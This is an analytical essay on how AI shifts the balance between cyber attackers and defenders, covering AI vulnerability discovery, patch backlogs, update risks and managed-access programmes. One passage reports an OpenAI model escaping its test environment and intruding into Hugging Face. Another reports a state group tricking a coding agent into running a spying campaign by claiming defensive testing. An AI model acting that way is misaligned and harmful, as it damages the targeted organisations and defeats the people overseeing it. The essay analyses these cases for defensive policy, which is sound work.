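Finding flaws is only part of attack and defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, then asked how AI at different levels of ability would change them. Some of the main effects are:

| Level of AI | Helps defenders | Helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
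| Status quo: useful, but needs supervision | Moderately skilled staff can secure systems better and get through alerts faster | Experts write exploits faster, and programmers produce more code that needs defending |
| Reliable and independent | Small organisations get round-the-clock monitoring | Less skilled people can attack, and each attacker can run many agents |
| Expert | Any organisation can configure its defences as well as the largest companies do | Many more attackers have the skills of the best state hackers |
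| Hard limits: better than any human, but still bound by mathematics | Proofs that software is secure hold against any intelligence, provided their assumptions are true | AI may break encryption that people believe to be secure but haven't proved to be |

The arguments do not all switch from favouring one side to favouring the other at the same capability level. It is hardest to tell which side gains at the expert level. Security specialists commonly think that the best attackers can get into any target given enough time. If so, attackers would often win when both sides have expert AI. But Lohn notes that this depends on there being many new flaws and techniques left to discover, so the answer again depends on N. He also thinks that small organisations with expert AI could become harder to break into than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

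Defenders have some advantages at every level of AI capability. An attacker inside someone else's network has to run a small model there or send data out to a larger one, and either can reveal the intrusion. The defender can run the largest model it can afford on its own machines. Defenders can also deliberately slow activity on their networks, for instance by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. This inconveniences an office, but a ten-minute delay hurts an attacker who relies on speed much more.

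Lohn doesn't expect all AI skills to reach a given level at the same time. For example, AI might find flaws like an expert while still writing unreliable code, which would be bad for defenders because flaws would be found faster than they could be repaired. When he wrote in early 2025, AI needed step-by-step guidance for most security work. The agents behind the PHP and Linux discoveries of 2026 clearly no longer needed that guidance to find flaws, but it's less clear that AI can repair them without it. According to CSET's summary of Lohn's analysis, defenders can gain more than attackers if AI secures systems reliably and defenders keep up with the faster flow of discoveries.

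### The cost of running the best models everywhere

Older automated security tools needed little computing, but the most capable AI systems need a lot each time they run, and more when they work for longer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even defenders with access to the best models may therefore be unable to afford to run them on everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to run them on one promising part of a system.

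Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $5,000 and a company runs 1,000 programs. Searching them all would cost $5 million. With $500,000 the company can search 100, and an attacker who spends $5,000 on a program chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking one the company hasn't searched.

CNAS's argument is much weaker for software that many companies share. If 10,000 companies use the same program, a single $5,000 search that leads to a fix costs 50 cents per company. The argument is strongest for code that only one organisation runs. Such code is common. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that even companies that rent Google's infrastructure often have enough software of their own to need separate investment in security. Falling prices only partly help defenders, because the newest models may stay expensive, and a company that searches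 all its code with last year's model can still miss flaws that only this year's model finds.

### Does the defenders' stage arrive?

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer expects the same sequence for a different reason. He thinks attackers will gain at first because many organisations treat security as paperwork and will adopt AI slowly. Once these organisations adopt it, he expects defenders to gain more, because AI is good at spotting patterns, which helps detection, and bad at deception, which the most ambitious attacks need.

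Maschmeyer's main example is from 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own AI agents spotted the intruder, which had taken 17,600 actions in four days. The case supports his view that AI attackers can be noisy, but the intruder did get in. OpenAI hadn't sent it there, so its behaviour is a poor guide to an agent that a spy agency has trained to stay hidden.

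Software security reaches the stage that favors defenders only if they find most of the existing flaws and keep ahead of new ones. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month, and each side takes an average of ten months to find a given flaw. Attackers find about five of each month's ten flaws first and keep each for about ten months before defenders find it too, so they hold about 50 at any time. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still find about five a month first but keep each for only about a month, so they hold about five. If AI also lets programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, attackers hold about 50 again.

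Searching code before its release can prevent this. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release. But later searches may find bugs that earlier ones missed, so the code's owners have to keep searching old code too.

Many organisations won't do any of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve turns down only because defenders' effort rises along with attackers'. If defenders' effort stays at zero, attackers can keep using every flaw they find, and better AI only helps them find more. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are close to that position, with old software, few security staff and slow updates. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted log-ins that require a second proof of identity.

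This neglect made some sense while skilled attackers were scarce. A 1% chance of getting $5,000 from a small firm doesn't justify a day of a skilled attacker's time, but it easily justifies spending $2 on computing. Murphy and Stone expect these firms to invest more in defence, but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage.

The two stages can therefore happen at the same time in different places. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI to make code much more secure in the long run, but expects a rough transition for people who are slow to install patches or rely on old systems. A browser maker could be well into the defenders' stage while users who are slow to update are worse off than before.

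### Why no technology has a fixed balance

Some writers on security object to the idea that a technology favours one side. The Course Correct, a blog that draws on the security-studies literature, points out that the relative cost of attack and defence depends on the attacker, target and aim. In its hypothetical example, seizing half of a mountainous country costs the invader three times what it costs to stop the invasion. Seizing the whole country costs only about as much as preventing that, because the country has too few people to defend all its territory.

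When two rivals could each attack the other, each direction of attack has its own balance between offence and defence. If the same invader would have to spend six times as much to defend itself as its neighbour would spend to attack, both countries have a reason to strike first, despite the mountains. Defences can also backfire. In the blog's example, the exposed country's border walls stop armies but also make it safer for another neighbour to release a biological weapon, because the disease is less likely to spread back.

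These examples show what is possible rather than what is common, and the problem of striking first hardly applies to a hospital facing criminals. Still, Garfinkel and Dafoe accept the basic point. They define the offense-defense balance for a given aim, form of conflict and set of actors, and they describe a case in which the stage that favors defenders probably never arrives. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors therefore leads to more hits on the ship, and the ship can't keep adding interceptors per missile because they would get in one another's way.

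Deceptive emails are more like missiles than software flaws. A company can fix a flaw once, but attackers can keep sending new emails, and each one is another chance to fool someone. Each email also gives the company another chance to notice the campaign. In CSET's model, attackers who want to avoid notice may send so few emails that a person could write them, even if AI makes each one more convincing. Organisations that attackers already target may therefore see little change, while those that were too obscure to attract carefully written emails may start to receive them.

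## From finding a software flaw to an installed patch

To protect users from a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, write a patch, release the patch and install it on every affected machine. The protection delay d for a single flaw is the time from the first of these steps to the last. AI can now find and confirm flaws in some programs within hours, and it can write many of the patches. It has done much less to speed up installation.

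CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the Linux kernel, went through most of these steps in the autumn of 2026. Hackaday describes it as a memory error in the code that sets up network connections, in which one part of the kernel frees memory that another part may still be reading. The error dated back to version 4.4, from early 2016. It is unusually dangerous because an attacker needs no account on the machine. Anthropic researcher Xinyang Ge reported it, and Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a demonstration attack that took complete control of some servers.

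The fix took four lines of code, and the kernel's developers had released corrected versions by mid-October. But most people get Linux from an organisation that packages the kernel with other software, and on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the best known, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the networking feature that Claude's demonstration relied on, and noticed what seemed to be scans for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by then, perhaps because the flaw is harder to exploit than its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 suggests.

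### Finding flaws, 2024 to 2026

The best-measured early results come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system had to find and patch them without human help. According to DARPA's published results, the systems in the August 2024 semifinal found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final a year later, the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The average task cost about $152, and the average patch took 45 minutes. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results are pooled, so no single system did as well, and DARPA could check them against a list of the planted flaws, which ordinary maintainers don't have.

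Google has used AI systems to find and fix flaws in real code. Big Sleep, which found the SQLite bug of 2024, found another SQLite flaw in 2025 that, according to Google, attackers already knew about and were about to use. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, mainly repairs flaws. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and researchers reviewed each one before sending it. Individuals have also found flaws with less equipment. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's o3 model and no other tools.

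These numbers looked small by October 2026, when OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first narrowed the kernel's 40 million lines of code to the roughly 7% that matters for security and that an ordinary user's programs can reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws in that code in 12 hours. Testing took 30 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, and each exploit gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

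An attacker can use any of the 948 only after gaining some access to the machine, for example through a stolen password or a hacked web application. OpenAI's researchers warn that, for at least the next few years, a well-resourced attacker with any account on a machine that lacks the latest patches effectively has full control of it.

The figures are a company's claims about its own product, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* compares the announcement to guerrilla marketing. But Linux development is public, so outsiders can check the flaws as fixes appear. Other people were already finding some of them. When the ten-day project ended, developers had patched 61 flaws, had patches waiting for 43 more and were publicly discussing another 299. TechRadar counts these among OpenAI's 948 findings, which would mean that others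 knew of up to 43% of them. Hackaday counts the patched ones as different flaws, which would make the overlap much smaller.

### Filtering out false findings

A list of possible flaws is useful only if someone can tell which are real. Grant Bourzikas, the chief security officer of Cloudflare, found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. It also covers very little ground by itself. In a program of 100,000 lines, one agent working alone gets through less than 1% of the code. R&D World describes the system that Cloudflare built around Claude Mythos Preview to deal with both problems. It has eight stages:

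1. Recon: agents map the code and decide what to search.
2. Hunt: about 50 agents search in parallel, each for one kind of attack in one area.
3. Validate: a separate agent tries to disprove every finding.
4. Gapfill: agents search areas that the hunters covered badly.
5. Dedupe: the system merges reports of the same flaw.
6. Trace: for a flaw in shared code, an agent checks whether an outsider can reach it in each program that uses that code.
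7. Feedback: results from tracing guide new searches.
8. Report: the system writes up what is left.

The validating agent runs on a different model with different instructions, and it can't file findings of its own. The change of model is important, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the hunters produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real, and the validator discards 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. That leaves 90 real findings and 90 false ones. A second validator with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would leave 81 real and 9 false. A second validator that makes exactly the same mistakes would remove nothing. Even with unrelated mistakes, the two validators would together discard 19 real flaws, which an attacker may still find.

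A working exploit is better evidence than a validator's opinion, though it can mislead too. In an early test, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits of the Linux kernel. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits took control through a different, unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. A patch for the assigned flaw would have left those 20 working. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw, and its researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

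Sometimes few findings remain after filtering. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported that Mythos found one confirmed, low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, after earlier AI tools had found more. This is only one program, but it fits the idea that current tools can run short of flaws to find in heavily searched code.

### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

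A confirmed finding goes to the program's maintainers, and there are often very few of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of its security tools, cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. The Linux kernel has far more people, but according to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical articles, its security list went from receiving two or three reports a week to five to ten a day by spring 2026, more than a tenfold increase.

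An invented example shows what this does to a small project. Suppose its maintainers can triage 12 reports a month, which means reading each one, checking it and deciding how urgent it is. They normally receive 10, so they keep up. AI then raises the number of reports to 100 a month:

| Situation | Reports received a month | Reports triaged a month | Backlog after six months | Wait for a new report |
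|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | 0 | Under a month |
| AI finds flaws | 100 | 12 | 528 | 44 months |
| AI also doubles the speed of triage | 100 | 24 | 456 | 19 months |
| AI makes triage ten times faster | 100 | 120 | 0 | Under a month |

Doubling the speed of triage reduces the backlog by only 14%, because the backlog depends on the difference between the number of reports received and the number handled. Sorting reports by severity can help more. If only five of the 100 reports are serious and the maintainers could recognise those five at a glance, they could handle all five in the month they arrive. However, most of the work of triage is recognising which reports are serious.

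This is a reason for the finders to do the sorting, since they have more money and staff than most maintainers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays security engineers to check AI findings, merge duplicates and review patches before maintainers see them. In its first five days, across several projects, the programme found hundreds of issues for review and got dozens of patches accepted.

Backlogs can also shrink. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote on 8 November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Even if that holds up, the kernel is a poor guide to a library with two volunteers, because the kernel has paid developers from many large companies.

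Fixes are hard to count accurately. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. People marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software judged another 500,000 or more to be fixed. The larger number depends on the accuracy of that automatic judgement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that the strongest results for AI repair still come from pilots and controlled settings, not wide use.

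### A thousand fixes in a month

Microsoft has the staff to handle its own backlog, but its customers then face a backlog of patches to install. Its monthly fixes rose from nearly 200 in June 2026 to 974 in September and peaked in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the November figure at 1,093, about eleven times the 2025 average. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Its MDASH system coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents that look for flaws and check them, according to the German site Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft*.

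Companies often test updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software they depend on. Testing is harder to skip when a batch is large. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a given company, independently of the others. With 100 fixes, the chance of at least one problem is about 10%. With 1,093 fixes, it is about 66% (1 − 0.999^1093). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Socura in which 22% of heads of security in the UK said they had called in sick or booked holiday to avoid the day of Microsoft's monthly release.

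Few of these flaws lead to a detected attack. When Microsoft released fixes for 1,093 flaws in November, attackers were already using only one of them. By then, software makers and researchers had registered about 95,000 CVEs in 2026, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added 217 flaws to its catalogue of those known to have been exploited. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, advises security teams to concentrate on the flaws in that catalogue. He says 44% of them are in remote-access tools, systems for managing other computers, and devices at the edge of a network.

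That is sensible advice for a team with more patches than it has time to install, but CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only after someone has exploited it. The catalogue therefore can't help the first victims, and it misses attacks that nobody noticed. Someone who waited for the catalogue before patching Copy Fail would have started patching after the attacks began.

### Why a published fix starts the attackers' clock

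Attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw, as the Copy Fail example showed. Once a fix is public, defenders are therefore in time only if i, the time to install it, is no longer than a. In June 2026 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that could let an attack spread from machine to machine by itself, but rated attacks as unlikely. Dustin Childs, of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, disagreed, and said in Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* (2026) that researchers everywhere were already working backwards from the patch to an exploit.

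Attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws that already had a patch. According to Help Net Security, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from roughly 3 a month to 7. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches. But the number of patches also doubled over the same months, which could explain some of the increase without AI.

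Attackers can start work before most users have a patch to install. Patching CVE-2026-98432 involved two delays, first while Ubuntu or Red Hat packaged and tested the new kernel, and then while administrators installed it. Packaging took about two weeks, so if an attacker had needed ten days, even an administrator who installs every update within the hour would have been too late.

### How long attackers and defenders take

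Three companies publish figures that people often quote together, though they measure different things. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, compares the date of the first known attack on a flaw with the date of its patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the results. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, counts how many were exploited on or before the day their CVE was published. Verizon, the telephone company, estimates how long organisations take to install patches (Tenable, 2026).

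| Source | What it measures | Flaws covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time from patch to first known attack | Flaws that attackers used | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share that attackers used by the day of CVE publication | Flaws with first evidence of attacks that year | About 24% in 2024, 29% in 2025 |
| Verizon | Median time to a complete fix | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier |

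Mandiant's average of −7 days could be negative even if most attacks came after the patch. Suppose attackers use three flaws 40 days before the patch and seven flaws 7 days after it. The average is (−120 + 49)/10, or about −7 days, although defenders had a week to install seven of the ten patches. Similarly, about 71% of the flaws VulnCheck counted for 2025 had no known attack until after publication. So the drop from 63 days is alarming, but it doesn't mean that fast patching has become pointless.

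The 50 days between one company's figure of −7 and another's of 43 also don't measure exposure, because one figure is an average, the other is a median, and they cover different flaws. All three figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

Verizon's data contain a better argument that patching has hit a limit. CISO Platform, a site for security managers, reports that the median organisation had 11 flaws from CISA's catalogue to fix in one year and 16 in the next. Meanwhile, the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying these gives about 4.2 flaws fixed in each year. This is a rough sum, because it combines a median with an overall share, but it looks just like the maintainers' queue: capacity stayed the same and all the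 extra work went into the backlog. (The 43-day median presumably describes fixes that organisations finished, since with 26% fixed the typical flaw was still open somewhere.)

These figures are also dated. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the incidents in the report run from November 2024 to October 2025, before AI multiplied the number of patches. Exploited flaws already accounted for 31% of breaches in that period, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years.

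An expert group convened by the US National Academies expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), it argues that AI can easily speed up finding flaws and writing exploits, while checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining systems are harder to speed up because they involve many connected systems and organisations. In the longer term, it expects AI to help defenders more, partly because they can see their own networks in full and attackers can't.

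### Automatic updates and bad ones

The simplest way to shorten i is to install updates without asking anyone. Browsers already do this, and it generally works well. But a bad update can spread as fast as a good one. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's protection software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the disruption to airlines and hospitals lasted for days because many of the machines could no longer start properly and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

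Sending an update to a few machines first limits this kind of damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the others would have received a working update somewhat late. An hour's delay matters during an attack like the one on PHP, but it is very short compared with the median of 43 days, so for most organisations there is little conflict between updating carefully and updating much faster.

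Some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's disclosure. Bourzikas thinks this is the wrong target, because patching faster than a company can run its own tests produces worse bugs than the ones it removes. He would rather arrange networks so that an attacker who exploits one flaw can't reach everything. In the notation used here, that lengthens *a* instead of shortening *d*, and it also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

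Malicious updates are harder to catch than broken ones. Hackaday reports that on 29 October 2026 someone published a malicious version of Anthropic's coding extension in the marketplace for Cursor, a program for writing software. It had the official extension's identity, so people with automatic updates received it. Cursor says at most 5,000 users installed it in about eleven hours. Sending the update to a few users first would not have helped much, because the extension appeared to work normally. Users would have been better protected if they had waited a day before installing non-urgent updates.

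### Faster releases, temporary shields and safer code

Fixes also have to wait for the next release. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release and three or four for a weekly one. OpenSSH's developers want to shorten this wait by releasing fixes more often. But organisations that test every release by hand have to test four times as often when releases are weekly instead of monthly. They may respond by skipping some releases and so lose the benefit.

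Before a patch is ready, a temporary shield can block the behaviour a flaw depends on. For CVE-2026-98432, administrators could switch off the affected networking feature, and Red Hat published firewall rules that drop an unusual type of traffic almost nobody needs. OpenAI and Cisco have since released Shirudo, an open-source tool that applies small shields like these to running Linux systems without a restart. Help Net Security's *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month* (2026) describes it as protection during the weeks a Linux patch can take.

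If a shield takes s days to put in place, protection begins after s days rather than d, and the patch can follow later. For the flaw in CVE-2026-98432, s could have been an afternoon, while d was more than two weeks. But somebody has to write the shield, and somebody has to install it on each machine, so it doesn't protect owners who never hear about the flaw. Attackers can also study a published shield for clues, as they study patches. Shields can be incomplete, too. Switching off the networking feature did not affect connections that programs had already opened for incoming traffic, so administrators also had to restart those programs.

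Some flaws can be prevented when code is written, so no patch is needed. Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, including the kind behind CVE-2026-98432, because their compilers reject code that could cause them. Google says that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing most new code in such languages without rewriting the old code. Old code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws each year as people find and fix them, so most of the benefit came from making new code safe. It is uncertain whether old code can still be left in place now that AI can search it thoroughly enough to find flaws like the kernel error, which was about ten years old.

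Safer languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. In autumn 2026 a researcher using groups of AI agents found that, on some Linux systems, OpenSSH would accept almost any very long password for certain locked accounts. It resulted from the combination of three sensible decisions that different developers had made years apart. Hackaday reports that attackers were soon using the flaw, and on 9 November CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. Their deadline for Copy Fail, six months earlier, had been 16 days after disclosure.

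## Giving defenders access before attackers

Faster patching shortens d, the protection delay. AI companies can also lengthen h, the defenders' head start, by letting defenders use a capable model while keeping it from everyone else. This is usually called managed access, and Anthropic and OpenAI both built large programmes for it in 2026.

### Why restriction only buys time

Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, matching that level quickly gets cheaper. She thinks something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

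A government that wants to limit who builds the most advanced models can watch a few enormous computing clusters. Keeping criminals from gaining the ability to hack a power grid is harder, because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

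She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads, to prepare for its spread. Delaying the release of open-weight models lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. An earlier forecast lets defenders start on work that doesn't need the model, such as planning how to recover from a large attack, though it doesn't give them the model any sooner.

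Some people reply that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner accepts that this works in some cases. It works much better for a company that adopts each new model within weeks than for a hospital that takes a year.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, turns the same idea into an economic model. Each actor compares how much it values a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the authorities will allow, so the authorities have to keep more of them out. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same, and they fail if enforcement takes more effort than the authorities can sustain.

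To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten dangerous groups would pay for a capability at today's cost, the cost halves every six months, and each halving doubles the number of groups that would pay. If the authorities can track 80 groups, they reach their limit after 18 months. An export control that doubles the cost for everyone gives them six more months, as does doubling the number of groups they can track.

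Sytsma recommends choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, and using the time gained to build defences. He also recommends controlling the other things an attacker needs to do harm with AI. Such controls seem to suit biology better than software, because making a biological weapon requires laboratory materials, while a hacker needs little beyond a computer and a target.

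### From a proposal to two programmes

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Under IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest to everyone except a few defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who worked on the proposal, recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that it included a "rapid response force" of organisations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

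All three were launch partners when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

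OpenAI, by contrast, let anyone use its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but used separate software to screen requests about hacking. In August, it introduced two tiers that relax these limits for approved users (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the screening. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse fewer requests.

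So Glasswing started with a list of important organisations, and Daybreak started with an application form. The two became more alike on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules for each:

| Tier | Who can join | What the tier is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, with a decision in about two days | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
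| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users, with a decision in two weeks or more | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
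| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, confirming exploits, authorised test attacks |

The tiers greatly affect what the models will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multi-stage attacks five times each. Outside the programme, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks.

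OpenAI's test used requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a log-in. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Daybreak Blue 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue scored close to the public version because it relaxes the screening software but keeps the model's training to refuse such requests. Its score doesn't measure how useful it is for the defensive work it is meant for, which the screening used to interrupt. The 95.0% reflects willingness to comply more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model at turning known flaws into exploits, but the general model did better on a harder test of exploit writing under its standard limit and wrote more detailed reports.

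Four successes in 50 would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, so both companies also monitor approved users. Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It requires access keys to expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. For the two higher tiers, it also requires background checks on staff. OpenAI checks identities and monitors use, and since September it has required individual users to log in with a physical security key. But organisations declare for themselves that they meet many of Anthropic's security requirements, and neither company can see what someone does with an exploit after copying it out of the model.

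### How long the head start might last

The easiest way for attackers to match Mythos would be to use an open-weight model. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that these models usually trail the best models by about eight months, somewhat longer than the four to seven months that the British and American government institutes found for cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after Glasswing's launch. Those developers might wait to release their models, but they might also release them without safeguards.

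An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the institutes' July test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task was to attack a simulated company network with weak defences, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten tries, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. Another test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best closed models turned about 20 of these flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits.

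Attackers who can retry could already use a one-in-ten success rate, so by July the defenders' head start was close to over for weakly defended networks. They still had one for browser exploits. The comparison is limited because the V8 result comes from a single benchmark and the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards. An attacker using those models through their normal websites would have done worse.

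Several things could make h shorter than the usual lag suggests. Someone could steal the model, which would immediately end defenders' head start over whoever had the copy. A rival could collect many of the model's answers and train its own model on them, which Ee and Kraprayoon consider extremely hard to stop. Or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

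Attackers can also misuse a model while it is still on the developer's servers. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, but the group had not needed to download the model. For an attacker who can misuse a new model this way, h is close to zero.

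### A browser, a hospital and an industrial controller

The same programme can give defenders very different head starts because they join at different times. Three examples are a browser maker that was a Glasswing launch partner, a company that joined in June and makes industrial controllers (small computers that run equipment such as pumps), and a hospital that got access when Defense Access opened in October. The access dates in the table are real, but d and a are assumptions. The controller's d is long because it includes 90 days to find and fix the flaws, then up to a year until the plant next shuts down for maintenance.

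| | Browser | Hospital | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access begins, in days after 7 April | 0 | 182 | 56 |
| Protection delay (d) | 100 days | 120 days | 455 days |
| Protection in place | Day 100 | Day 302 | Day 511 |
| Attack delay (a) | 7 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Shortest head start that is enough (d − a) | 93 days | 106 days | 395 days |
| Earliest day attackers can have a comparable model without winning | Day 93 | Day 288 | Day 451 |

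If attackers have a comparable model after four or eight months, only the browser is protected in time. At the far end of Anthropic's range, about day 421, the hospital has finished too, but the controller still hasn't.

The hospital is late because it begins half a year after the browser maker, though it needs a head start only 13 days longer. If it had joined at the launch, it would have been in time on any of these estimates. The controller is late because it needs a head start of 13 months, so earlier access would help it less. Even if its maker had joined at the launch, the controller would have been in time only near the far end of Anthropic's range. A barrier between the controller and the internet would protect it more dependably. If the plant could install one within 30 days of the maker joining, the controller would be safe from outside attacks by day 86.

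These calculations treat each defender's work as one large job. In practice, the browser maker releases fixes one at a time, and each release starts a shorter race that automatic updates usually help the browser maker win. The hospital also depends on fixes from other companies, so it doesn't fully control its d.

### Who is left out and who decides

The most common objection to managed access is that it protects organisations already well protected. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first partners are among the most advanced in the software business, while hospitals, utilities and ports often have old systems and few security staff. Supporters can reply that a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux is fixed for everyone who installs the update, but the update won't fix flaws in a hospital's own code or a badly configured network.

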